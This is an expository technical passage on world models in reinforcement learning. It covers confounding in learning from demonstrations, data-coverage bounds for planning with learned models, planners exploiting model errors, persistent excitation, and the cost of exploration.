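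Recordings of a walker who sees obstacles that the camera misses can mislead a model, even if they contain many examples of every action. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this kind of problem with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one.

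In the recordings, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. A model that doesn't see the expert's information learns that opening either box yields a prize. This prediction is always correct when the expert chooses the box, but someone who uses the model to choose will find the prize only half the time.

The mistake is to treat the action as a clue. Let $\theta$ be the box that holds the prize and $a$ the box opened. *Conditioning* on the action means asking what usually follows when we see the expert take it:

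$$P(\text{prize}\mid a)=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid a)\,P(\text{prize}\mid a,\theta)$$

When the expert opens box 1, the prize must be in box 1, so $P(\theta=1\mid a=1)=1$ and the probability of a prize is $1\times1+0\times0=1$. *Intervening*, written $do(a)$ as before, here means choosing a box without knowing $\theta$:

$$P(\text{prize}\mid do(a))=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(\text{prize}\mid a,\theta)$$

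The choice of box now gives no information about where the prize is, so each location keeps its original probability of 1/2. The probability of a prize is $\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times0=\tfrac12$.

Statisticians call $\theta$ a *confounder* because it influences both the action and the outcome. No one can detect the error from the recordings alone, because they would look the same if both boxes contained prizes. Yu uses a similar construction to prove that two environments can produce identical recordings and still respond differently to an intervention, even when both actions are common.

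Ortega and colleagues focus mainly on sequence models that imitate an expert by generating actions and then reading them back as part of the history. Such a model can treat its own guess as evidence from the expert, an error they call *self-delusion*. For example, a language model that has just generated "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" may continue as if someone who had read the menu wrote that sentence.

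They tested the effect with five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model of this expert starts by playing machine 3 at random, and loses. Losing is three times as likely on a bad machine, so the probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20% to 8%. But if the model treats its own choice as the expert's, it also counts the choice as evidence, because the expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 if it is the best. Together, the two factors raise the probability from 20% to 33%. After five straight losses on machine 3, the probability reaches 89%.

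In the simulated runs, two of the three models that conditioned on their own actions settled mostly on a wrong machine. One played the same bad machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. When the models treated their past actions as interventions, all three mostly played the best machine in the last ten rounds.

Ortega and colleagues note that the problem persists even if the dataset contains every possible sequence of actions and observations. It disappears if no hidden factor influenced the actions, and it becomes negligible if the observations reveal the hidden factor well enough. If the boxes were glass, for example, the model could already see anything it might infer from the expert's choice.

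If the factor stays hidden, one proposal is to keep the expert available during training. The model chooses an action, which is added to the history, and the expert then shows what they would have done. The model's loss depends on the probability it gave to the expert's choice. Old recordings can't replace the expert, because once the model departs from the recorded action, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Switching to another recording that starts with the model's action doesn't help either, since the prize may have been in a different place in that recording.

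False associations can also come from visible information. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes hidden information from causal confusion, where the expert's action correlates with a visible but irrelevant feature of earlier states. The Atari simulators that could link a new ball to a jiggling paddle had a similar problem, since both were visible.

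### Information that the model leaves out

Engineers can also create a confounder by simplifying the model. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that visits a forest, where it is equally likely to meet a teddy bear or a grizzly. Hugging the teddy bear earns a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns 0. To save computation, a *partial model* predicts the reward from the plan "visit the forest, then hug", without predicting which bear appears.

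The recorded agent could see the bear, so it mostly hugged teddy bears and ran from grizzlies. The model therefore learns that a hug earns almost 1, but an agent that hugs whatever it meets would earn $0.5\times1+0.5\times(-0.5)=0.25$ on average. Even if the recorded agent had chosen wrongly one time in ten, the model would predict 0.85. When the agent can also stay at home and earn 0.6, a planner using this model chooses the forest, where even perfect choices earn only 0.5 on average.

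Any information that the policy uses and the model lacks is a confounder in this sense. An ordinary step-by-step rollout, which predicts each full observation and feeds it back into the model, avoids the error because it predicts the bear before it predicts the result of the hug. The direct multi-step models of the last section, which take a starting state and a list of actions, can make this error. Rezende and colleagues cite a multi-step model by Asadi and colleagues as an example. Such models avoid the error in deterministic environments, where the starting state and the actions determine the outcome, but can make it when something random happens along the way and the recorded agent reacts to it.

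Generating every image is slow, so Rezende and colleagues looked for the least information that a partial model needs. One answer is to record the action the agent intended before random exploration changed it. If $z$ is the intended action, $a$ the executed one and $y$ the reward, then

$$p(y\mid do(a))=\sum_z p(z)\,p(y\mid z,a)$$

Suppose the agent always intends to hug teddy bears and run from grizzlies. It earns 1 when it hugs as intended, and −0.5 when it intends to run but exploration makes it hug. It has each intention half the time, so the formula gives the correct value of 0.25. The model doesn't need information about the bear's appearance, because the agent's intention already identifies the kind of bear.

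The method still depends on exploration, because otherwise no recording would show a hug that the agent meant to avoid. If the agent replaces 1% of its actions with a random choice between hugging and running, an unintended hug happens about once in 400 visits to the forest.

Rezende and colleagues compared planning with ordinary and corrected partial models. With a simple tree search, only the ordinary model failed the version of the bear task that lets the agent stay at home, and it also earned visibly less than the corrected model in a small version of Pac-Man. In a 3D maze where food appeared at random on the left or right, the corrected model's rollouts correctly contained food about half the time, while the ordinary model's contained it too often. The correction makes a model reliable under changes to the agent's policy, but not under changes to the environment.

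### What random actions can repair

If the model sees everything relevant and the only problem is that some actions are rare, any share of random actions helps. If the walker that always steps right instead chooses 10% of its steps by a fair coin toss, it steps left 5% of the time, and the loss from ignoring the action rises from zero to 0.29 bits per step. Nobody has to record which steps were random, because the walker's position and action fully determine its next position.

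Hidden information is harder to deal with. If the expert with the two boxes picks at random 20% of the time, the recordings still show a prize in 90% of cases instead of the correct 50%. Analyzing only the random picks gives the right answer, but that requires a record of which picks were random. Recording the expert's intended choice alongside the executed one also works, for the same reason as with the bears. Without either record, every pick would have to be random. Rezende and colleagues warn that policies that ignore the state like this need an enormous amount of data to reach interesting situations in a complex environment.

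Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, measured how much random actions in the training data help prediction in three simulated multi-agent coordination tasks. In one, agents have to use a notch in the wall to pass each other in a narrow corridor. The researchers replaced a share $\sigma$ of each agent's expert actions with random ones, trained world models on the recordings, and tested them on an adversarial policy far from the demonstrations. Prediction error fell steadily as $\sigma$ rose, by up to a factor of about 100 in the navigation task. Adding more demonstrations at the same $\sigma$ made little difference.

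Ghosh and colleagues call the agents' hidden intentions confounders, but they assume that intentions affect the next state only through the agents' actions, all of which the model receives. The experiment therefore mainly shows that randomness separates actions that otherwise always occur together. It is weaker evidence about cases like the two boxes, where the hidden fact affects the outcome directly.

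In their theory, the amount of data needed for a given error bound also grows with the number of agents. For environments small enough to list in a table, they bound the error by a constant times $1/\sqrt{N\sigma^n}$, where $N$ is the number of recordings and $n$ the number of agents. With $\sigma=0.1$, each additional agent multiplies the number of recordings needed for the same bound by ten. More randomness did not always help, and very high values of $\sigma$ made the models transfer less well to altered environments. Ghosh and colleagues advise against uniform random actions outside simulation unless a separate safety system is in place.

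### What can work without random actions

Prior knowledge can resolve ambiguities in the recordings. In the control example, an engineer who knows that $b=1$ can work out that $a=1$ from the same data. A programmer who builds in the rule that left steps mirror right steps gets a correct model of the dry corridor from recordings of right steps alone, but could never detect a mistake in the rule from those recordings.

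Architecture can also help in this way, though less. In the example of the walker who always heads for cell 50, a network that assumes each action has the same effect in every cell can learn what right steps do from one half of the corridor and what left steps do from the other. A drift toward the middle would fit the recordings equally well, but this network cannot easily represent one.

Nam and colleagues describe a more general case, in which each part of the next state depends on only a few parts of the current state and action. When a robot's hand moves through empty space, its next position depends on its current position and the command, but not on where a cup is. The recordings can then leave out most combinations of hand, cup and command, as long as they cover the inputs relevant to each part and the model has learned which inputs those are.

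Ghosh and colleagues tested a related idea by giving their model a mask that weights each input according to statistical tests of which variables influence which. The mask made no difference to predictions under new policies with full observations and the same $\sigma$. It helped when the agents saw only part of the environment or when the layout changed, but a corrupted mask was worse than none.

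Another option is to change the training target. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) attributes weak responses to actions to "visual inertia", a model's reliance on statistical regularities in the recordings to predict the future. The paper notes that the usual loss never compares the recorded action with an alternative for the same observed future, and it seeks a way to judge the alternatives using recorded pairs of action and consequence. Such a comparison could give rare actions more influence on training. But any training term that pushes a model to predict different results for different actions assumes that the actions do have different results, which is false for a robot already pressed against a wall.

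Models that predict compressed codes have a further weakness, because their training target is usually a code computed from the recorded future, which already contains the action's effect. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) points out that the predictor may then be able to match the target without using its action input. The paper argues that learning the effects of actions that weren't taken requires counterfactual targets, which show what would have followed those actions. A simulator can supply these by returning to the same state and trying a different action, but a real robot can rarely restore a scene exactly, especially after knocking over an object.

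## How does data coverage limit what a model can be trusted to predict?

In the last section's dry corridor example, a model was off by only 0.02 cells per step on its recordings but by 40 cells in a planner's forecast. Ross and Bagnell (2012) addressed such gaps in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where they proved a bound on how much an agent can lose by planning with a learned model. The bound depends on the model's average error on its training data and how far the agent's behavior departs from that data.

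### A bound on the cost of trusting a model

The theorem concerns an agent that incurs a known cost at each step and tries to keep the total low. A cost $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so later costs count for less. If $\gamma=0.9$ and each step costs between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$.

Ross and Bagnell start with a simple method they call Batch. It draws state-action pairs from an *exploration distribution* $\nu$, records what the real system does after each one, fits a model to the results and plans once with that model. The distribution can come from an expert, random actions or any other source, and $\nu(s,a)$ is the share of the data in which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

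If $T$ is the true transition and $\hat T$ the model's version, the model error is

$$\epsilon=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\nu}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big|T(s'\mid s,a)-\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\big|\Big].$$

The sum is called the L1 distance. It is 0 when the two distributions agree and 2 when they have no outcome in common.

The other ingredient compares a policy with the data. Let $D_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted as before. The *concentrability coefficient* is the largest ratio between this share and the data's:

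$$c(\pi)=\max_{s,a}\frac{D_\pi(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)}$$

If left steps from cell 7 make up one in 1,000 recorded steps but a fifth of the steps a new policy takes, the policy's coefficient is at least 200. If the recordings contain no such steps, the coefficient is infinite. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) traces the use of such coefficients back to work by Munos in 2003.

Now let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that the planner found, $\pi'$ any policy we want to compare it with, and $J$ the expected total cost in the real system. Theorem 3.1 of the paper is

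$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi')\;\le\;\epsilon_{\text{plan}}+\frac{c(\hat\pi)+c(\pi')}{2}\cdot\frac{\gamma C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\epsilon.$$

$C$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible cost of a single step. The planning error $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is the cost of $\hat\pi$ minus the cost of $\pi'$, both computed in the model, so it is at most zero if the planner has found the model's best policy.

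With $\gamma=0.9$ and $C=1$, the horizon factor $\gamma C/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 90. With $\gamma=0.99$ it is 9,900. For a model error of 0.001 and perfect planning, the bound on the excess cost is then:

| Both coefficients | $\gamma=0.9$ (largest possible difference: 10) | $\gamma=0.99$ (largest possible difference: 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 19.8 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 198 |
| 200 | 18 | 1,980 |

Suppose the model and its training error stay the same, and $\gamma=0.9$. With coefficients of 2, the agent loses at most 0.18 out of a possible 10. With coefficients of 200, the bound rises to 18, which is more than the agent could possibly lose, so it guarantees nothing.

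An error of 0.001 is also hard to certify. Each recorded transition shows one outcome, not the whole distribution, so nobody can measure the L1 distance directly from the data. Ross and Bagnell bound it by the square root of twice the model's excess log loss, which is the difference between its loss and the lowest possible loss. To guarantee 0.001 this way, the excess must be below half a millionth of a nat (a nat is about 1.4 bits).

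### Where the terms come from

The proof compares the two policies by way of the model. If $\hat J$ is the total cost that the model predicts, then

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi')=\big[J(\hat\pi)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-\hat J(\pi')\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi')-J(\pi')\big].$$

The middle bracket is the planning error. The other two measure the error in the model's estimate of each policy's cost. Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* that the proof bounds these two errors by applying the simulation lemma, a standard result, once to each policy.

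In the lemma, if the L1 distance at some step is $d$, the model has put $d/2$ of the probability on the wrong next states. Starting from a wrong state can change all later costs by at most $C/(1-\gamma)$ in total. The model can make such a mistake at every step, and the discounted number of steps at which the consequences can arrive is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying these gives $\frac{d}{2}\cdot\frac{\gamma C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ reflects how often the model can be wrong, and the other reflects how long each mistake affects later costs. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same quadratic dependence on the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$.

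In this argument, $d$ must be the average error on the state-action pairs that the policy visits, whereas $\epsilon$ is the average error on the recordings. The policy visits each pair at most $c(\pi)$ times as often as the pair appears in the recordings, so $d$ is at most $c(\pi)\,\epsilon$.

That limit can be reached. Suppose one state-action pair makes up one step in 2,000 of the data, and the model is completely wrong there (an L1 distance of 2) but perfect everywhere else. Its average error on the data is 0.001. A policy that spends a tenth of its time on that pair has a coefficient of at least 200, and the model's average error under that policy is 0.2. Ross and Bagnell also prove that the whole bound is tight, meaning that in some cases the agent loses exactly that much.

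The coefficient compares single steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* notes that coefficients for whole trajectories can be exponentially larger. The direct multi-step models described earlier face this coverage problem.

### How soon a rollout leaves the data

Long rollouts are at particular risk because each step is another chance to leave the data. Suppose a rollout has a 2% chance at each step of reaching a state-action pair that the recordings don't cover, and that it never returns. The probability that it has left the data after $k$ steps is $1-0.98^k$, which is 18% after ten steps and 64% after 50. If the chance per step is 0.2%, only about 10% of rollouts leave within 50 steps.

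A forecast that leaves the training data may still be right, since the model may generalize. But the calculation also treats each departure from the data as an accident, which is often wrong when a planner chooses the actions.

### Why planners find a model's mistakes

Where data is scarce, a model may overestimate some costs and underestimate others. A planner favors actions whose cost is underestimated over those whose cost is overestimated, so the learned policy leads to regions that appear low-cost only because data is lacking. Ross and Bagnell therefore expect large values of $c(\hat\pi)$ to be common in practice.

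Picking the plan with the best predicted score can by itself produce a large error. Suppose 1,000 candidate plans each have a true score of 5, where lower is better, and the model's estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking plan will have a predicted score of about 1.8, but its true score will still be 5. If the estimates are less accurate for plans that stray from the recordings, the planner will usually pick one of those plans, and it could be a bad one.

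Arumugam, Abel and colleagues call this *planner overfitting* in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), and others call it *model exploitation*. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) gives an example from a task in which the agent has to swing a ball on a string into a cup. When using a learned model, the planner often tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup.

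More computation can make the problem worse. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) studied planners that use publicly released latent world models. One task, Wall, requires steering through a door between two rooms to reach the position shown in a goal image. The planner sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, sampled new sequences around those, and repeated. After 11 rounds, its plans solved 56% of the 148 problems. After 30 rounds they solved 39%, and after 60 rounds 28%, even though the predicted cost kept falling.

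Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan from the same search had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%, so exploitation is common but far from universal.

Bad plans can be hard to catch by checking whether the predicted future looks unfamiliar. Tian and colleagues measured how far the predicted end state was from the nearest training example, and this distance separated failing plans from successful ones no better than chance. The planner had searched for a predicted future that resembled the goal, so even the failing plans appeared to end somewhere realistic. Limiting each action to the range in the training data helped on Wall, but it didn't change the share of lost solutions in a task with a robot arm and a cube. Most of the failing plans in the cube task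 combined ordinary actions into a sequence whose outcome the model mispredicted.

A different check worked better. A small network used each pair of consecutive predicted states to estimate the sum of the actions between them, and the planner penalized plans whose actual actions did not match that estimate. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model.

Some of the errors on Wall, however, came from position labels in the released data that disagreed with the images, rather than from poor coverage. Fine-tuning the model on corrected labels raised success to 82%. A planner can exploit any error that makes a plan look better than it is, whether or not missing data caused the error.

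*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. It proves that when the agent can choose from all policies, every model that fails to reproduce the true ranking exactly is exploitable, apart from degenerate cases. The reversal may be tiny. With rewards between 0 and 1, the paper limits its size to about $100\,\delta$ when the discount factor $\gamma=0.9$ and $10{,}000\,\delta$ when $\gamma=0.99$, where $\delta$ is the largest share of probability that the model misplaces for any state-action pair. Since $\delta$ is a maximum over all pairs, one pair missing from the data can make this limit useless.

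### Adding data from the current policy

Nobody knows in advance which policy the planner will find, so anyone using Batch has to prepare for all of them. Ross and Bagnell note that the best exploration distribution is then often uniform, with the same number of recordings for each state-action pair. In the ten-cell corridor, uniform coverage limits every coefficient to 20, the number of pairs. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from fixed recordings, also points out that in general this limit grows with the size of the state space.

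Their alternative is to find out where the planner goes and record data there. It works in rounds:

1. Plan with the current model to get a policy.
2. Collect new transitions, half from the exploration distribution and half from running that policy in the real system.
3. Add them to all the earlier data and refit the model.
4. Plan again with the new model.

If the model underestimates the cost of some region, the next policy goes there, the recordings show the true cost, and the refitted model can correct the mistake. The bound for the best policy found in any round is

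$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi')\;\le\;\bar\epsilon_{\text{plan}}+c(\pi')\cdot\frac{\gamma C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\bar\epsilon,$$

where the bars mark averages over the rounds. The coefficient of the learned policy has disappeared. Half of each round's data comes from that policy, so the policy can't visit any pair more than twice as often as the data does.

Suppose the planner's policy has a coefficient of 200 and the comparison policy has a coefficient of 2, with the other numbers as before. The bound is 9.1 for the batch method and 0.18 for the iterative method. If the coefficients are swapped, the iterative method's bound rises to 18, which guarantees nothing.

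The bound is only useful if $\bar\epsilon$ is small, and each round's error is measured partly on data from a policy that the model had not been trained on when the planner used the model. Ross and Bagnell therefore update the model with an online learning algorithm whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. The method then either finds a good policy or shows that no model of the chosen type fits the combined data well, in which case the engineer needs a richer type of model. With Batch, by contrast, a model can fit its training data well and still produce a bad policy.

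The remaining coefficient, $c(\pi')$, measures how well the exploration data covers the policy we hope to match. Ross and Bagnell call it inevitable, because an agent can't expect to compete with a policy that mostly visits states the data rarely covers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a similar result by Rashidinejad and colleagues for learning from a fixed dataset. Enough data leads to a nearly optimal policy if the best policy's coefficient is finite, but no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the behavior policy if that coefficient is infinite.

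An agent that can test its own policies needs data on the behavior of a good policy, which expert demonstrations may supply, and feedback on its own mistakes, so exploration doesn't have to cover every action in every state. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) applies a similar idea to current world models by correcting the trajectories that a planner produces and fine-tuning the model on them. However, each round of feedback requires running a policy based on a flawed model, which is much easier to accept in a simulator than on a real helicopter.

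When no new data can be collected, caution can remove the same coefficient. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) considers every model that fits the recordings nearly as well as the best one, scores each policy under the model least favorable to it, and chooses the policy with the best score. An untested shortcut then scores badly because at least one of the models predicts a bad outcome there. If the true system is among the candidate models, the remaining error depends only on how well the data covers the comparison policy. The drawback is that the agent may pass up an excellent shortcut because nobody recorded it.

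### The simulated helicopter

Ross and Bagnell compared Batch with the iterative method on a helicopter simulator with 21 state variables and 4 controls. In one task, the helicopter had to hover despite random forces, with or without a one-step delay in its controls. In the other, it had to circle a point four times with its nose toward the center. They tried three exploration distributions: the desired flight path with small random changes, an expert controller, and the expert with noise added to its controls. Both methods used linear models and the same amount of data, up to 10,000 transitions for hovering and 50,000 for circling. Ross and Bagnell repeated each experiment 20 times.

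The iterative method beat Batch in both tasks with all three exploration distributions. In each version of the hovering task, Batch did well with only one of the three, while the iterative method eventually did well with all of them. It also ended up hovering better than the expert, whose controller used a linear approximation of the true equations around the hover position. The random forces kept pushing the helicopter away from that position, and the iterative method fitted its linear model to the states the helicopter reached.

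An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng used the expert only in the first round. It improved at first and then stalled, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of further expert data. They keep exploration data at half of the total because a model might otherwise become less accurate on that data in order to fit the learned policy's data slightly better.

Vemula and colleagues later repeated the helicopter experiment with a planner that made a single pass of improvements around the desired flight path in each new model, instead of fully optimizing the policy. This less thorough planner learned a better policy from the same amount of real data. They attribute a similar gain in a maze task to the planner's focus on states with exploration data, which kept it from exploiting model errors elsewhere.

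A few thousand transitions near the right trajectories were enough to control a system with 21 state variables, which is far more complex than a toy maze. But the agent received those variables directly from the simulator and had access to the cost of every state. The experiment provides no evidence about models that have to learn from images.

### When a model can be right beyond its data

Ross and Bagnell's bound is a worst case. It covers the case where the model's errors occur exactly in the states the policy visits and each one leads to the most damaging mistake possible. Vemula and colleagues show how misleading the bound can be with a decision tree in which only the first choice matters. A model that is wrong only about that choice has a lower prediction error than one that is right about it and wrong everywhere else, yet the second model is better for planning.

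The coefficient can also be far too pessimistic, because it doesn't account for what a model can infer from one state about another. For example, suppose a system follows $x_{t+1}=ax_t+bu_t$ and the recordings only contain values of $x$ and $u$ between −1 and 1. A policy that takes the system to $x=10$ has an infinite coefficient. But if the model has the same linear form and its estimates of $a$ and $b$ are each within 0.001 of the true values, its prediction at $x=10$ and $u=1$ is off by at most 0.011.

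Uehara and Sun account for this by comparing errors instead of visits. Their coefficient is the largest ratio, over all the models under consideration, of a model's squared error on the policy's states to its squared error on the recorded ones. It is never larger than $c(\pi)$ and can be finite when $c(\pi)$ is infinite. For certain linear models, the data only has to cover every direction in which the policy moves. A similar relaxation applies to systems whose parts evolve separately, such as the robot hand and cup in the last section.

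These results assume that the true system is one of the candidates. A spring that behaves linearly when stretched by one centimeter may snap at ten, and recordings of small stretches would not reveal that.

### Persistent excitation

Control engineers studied a version of the coverage problem long before world models existed. *System identification* means fitting a mathematical model to a machine's recorded inputs and outputs. According to *Regularization and Bayesian Learning in Dynamical Systems* (2015), a 1965 paper by Åström and Bohlin laid the groundwork for doing this by maximum likelihood. Their paper also gave an early condition for how varied the inputs must be for the estimates to converge on the right values. Borghesi, Baroncini and colleagues write in *On Sufficient Richness for Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (2025) that such conditions came to be recognized as fundamental in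 the 1970s.

The usual name is *persistent excitation*. A signal $w_t$, such as the list of a system's states and inputs at time $t$, is persistently exciting if there are a window length $N$ and a number $\alpha>0$ such that, for every starting time $t$,

$$\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+N}w_\tau w_\tau^\top\ge\alpha I.$$

In words, the signal must vary by at least a fixed amount in every direction within every window of that length.

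The controller in the last section that always set $u=-0.5x$ fails this test. Its recordings of $(x,u)$ all lie along the direction $(1,-0.5)$, so they contain no variation in the perpendicular direction $(0.5,1)$. The two systems that fit the recordings equally well, $(a,b)=(1,1)$ and $(1.5,2)$, differ by exactly $(0.5,1)$. Random inputs add variation in that direction.

In 2005, Willems and colleagues showed that a single recording of a linear system can determine every trajectory the system could produce, provided the inputs are varied enough and can steer the system to any state. This result is known as the fundamental lemma. Van Waarde, De Persis and colleagues proved in *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets* (2020) that several short recordings also suffice if they are varied enough together. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026)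 describes extensions to wider classes of systems.

The lemma requires windows of $L+n$ consecutive inputs to span every possible direction in order to determine all $L$-step trajectories of a system with $n$ state variables and $m$ inputs. That takes at least $(m+1)(L+n)-1$ recorded steps. For a noise-free linear system as large as the simulated helicopter, with 21 state variables and 4 inputs, forecasting 50 steps would take at least 354 recorded steps. At the simulator's 20 steps per second, 354 steps is less than 18 seconds of flight.

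Ross and Bagnell object that guarantees based on persistent excitation hold only if the true system belongs to the class of models considered. Their delayed hovering task violates this condition because no model based only on the current state can represent the delay's effects. Even with perfectly varied data, the fitted model is then a compromise that is most accurate in the states that appear most often in the data.

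## Why is broad exploration easy in small environments and hard in large ones?

Persistent excitation requires variation in every direction, and a linear system with 25 variables has only 25 independent directions. A model that does not assume linearity may need data on combinations of values, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. An agent can try every combination within minutes in a toy environment, but not in any realistic time in a complicated one.

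### What "low-dimensional" means

For coverage, an environment's dimension is the number of state and action factors that can vary independently, not the number of pixels in an image of it. *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a swinging pendulum filmed at 128 × 128 pixels in three colors. Each frame contains 49,152 numbers, but two numbers, the angle and the angular velocity, describe the pendulum completely. A single frame shows the angle but not the angular velocity.

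They used video to estimate each system's *intrinsic dimension*, the smallest number of independent variables that fully describes it. First, they trained a network to predict the next frames through a compressed code. Then they measured how the number of codes near any given one grows with the search radius. Doubling the radius gives four times as many neighbors on a two-dimensional surface and eight times as many in three dimensions. The estimates were accurate for all the systems whose dimension was already known.

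A world model also has to cover the actions, so a pendulum with a motor has three dimensions in total. Describing a bin of ten rigid household objects at rest takes 60 numbers, three for each object's position and three for its orientation, however coarse the camera image is.

### Counting the combinations

Divide each dimension into ten bins, and call each combination of bins a cell. A point moving on a flat surface, with two position dimensions and two action dimensions, has $10^4$ cells. If an agent records 30 transitions a second and never visits a cell twice, it covers them all in about six minutes. Each further dimension multiplies the time by ten:

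| Independent dimensions | Cells | Recording time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $10^4$ | 6 minutes |
| 6 | $10^6$ | 9 hours |
| 8 | $10^8$ | 39 days |
| 10 | $10^{10}$ | 11 years |
| 25 | $10^{25}$ | $10^{16}$ years |

The last row corresponds to Ross and Bagnell's simulated helicopter, which has 21 state variables and 4 controls. Its $10^{16}$ years is several hundred thousand times the age of the universe. The same growth explains Ross and Bagnell's result that guarantees from uniform exploration weaken as the volume of the state-action space increases.

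The count is an extreme bound because it treats every cell as unrelated to its neighbors. Ross and Bagnell's linear model of hovering had only 525 parameters, and each transition helped estimate many of them, so about four minutes of simulated flight were enough when the controls had no delay. Most of the $10^{25}$ cells describe situations a competent pilot would never enter.

Recording time also depends on the number of bins per dimension. With two bins instead of ten, 25 dimensions give 34 million cells, which take 13 days to record. With three bins, recording takes about 900 years. Coarse bins may be good enough for a system that responds smoothly, but not for one in which a one-millimeter difference determines whether two parts touch.

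In another respect the count is too optimistic, because it assumes the agent can go straight to any unvisited cell. An agent that drew cells evenly at random would need about 98,000 draws to hit all $10^4$, which would take almost an hour instead of six minutes. Ross and Bagnell point out that even random draws are often possible only in a simulator that can start from any chosen state. A real agent has to reach a state before it can try anything there.

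### Why acting at random is not enough

In the dry corridor, a walker who picks each step by a fair coin toss takes 90 steps on average to get from one end of the ten cells to the other. With 100 cells, the average is 9,900 steps. The time grows roughly with the square of the length, so random steps eventually cover the whole corridor.

Now suppose that the corridor has 21 cells, and that one action advances the agent by a cell while the other sends it back to the start. To reach the far end, the agent has to advance 20 times in a row. If it picks its actions at random, the chance of doing so on any one try is

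$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{20}=\frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576},$$

or about one in a million. The first success takes 2.1 million steps on average, or 19 hours at 30 steps a second, and each additional cell roughly doubles the wait. An agent that deliberately went to each cell and tried both actions there would need fewer than 250 steps.

This environment has one state variable and 42 state-action pairs, so low dimension alone does not make exploration easy. Simple actions must also spread the agent through the environment, and in many practical tasks they don't. For example, one clumsy move can knock over a tower that took twenty careful moves to build. Some skill helps a great deal. An agent that advances 90% of the time reaches the far end of this environment in about 12% of its tries, and it still takes the other action often enough to record that action's effect.

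Visiting many states does not guarantee that the data covers many transitions either, since a walker who always steps right can pass through every cell. *PlayPolicy* (2026) reports a similar gap in a simulated task of reorienting an object. Two policies predicted the commands in held-out recordings about equally well, but one was deterministic, always giving the same command in a given situation, while the other sampled from several possible commands. The sampling policy covered 11 percentage points more of the orientations. The difference in transitions was much larger, with the sampling policy covering 84% and the deterministic policy 55%, because the deterministic policy reached many of the same orientations through a narrower set of motions.

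### The cost of exploring outside a simulator

On a real robot, every transition takes time to collect. *PlayPolicy* also measured how much a world model gained from more hours of autonomous play on a real robot. Its average error in predicting rotation 50 steps ahead fell from 35.0 degrees with 0.54 hours of data to 28.4 degrees with 5.11 hours. Assuming that the object would not turn gave an error of 38.6 degrees. Most of the improvement came in the first two hours. In total, the data grew a little less than tenfold, which is about the increase that one extra dimension requires in the table above.

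The robot could save time by choosing the actions whose results the model is least sure about. Yin and colleagues consider this ideal in principle, but they note that using a video model's uncertainty as a live reward can make the robot's behavior unstable and requires engineers to update the model frequently as data comes in. Each update changes which actions are rewarded, which makes the robot harder to monitor and keep safe. The team instead used an existing general-purpose robot policy to produce varied actions close to those it would normally take. This makes data collection more manageable but leaves out actions that the policy would be very unlikely to take.

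Exploring with a real vehicle also risks a crash. During training, Ross and Bagnell cut off any simulated hovering flight that strayed too far from the hover position, because the helicopter would have had to recover. A real helicopter that far out of position may hit the ground. Similarly, a driving model must predict what follows a swerve into oncoming traffic if a planner might evaluate one, but nobody should stage such a swerve on a public road to collect the data.

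### Random data in the early successes

Several early systems that learned from images avoided these problems because random behavior was enough for their tasks. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a separate model for each of two video games, each on 10,000 episodes of random play.

The first game was car racing seen from above, on randomly generated tracks, with controls for steering, acceleration and braking. The controller averaged 632 points when it received only the 32-number code of the current frame. When it also received the prediction network's hidden state, it averaged 906 over 100 trials, just above the 900 needed to solve the game. Random driving was therefore enough for the network to learn something useful about motion. However, the result is little evidence about long forecasts, because the controller never rolled the model forward.

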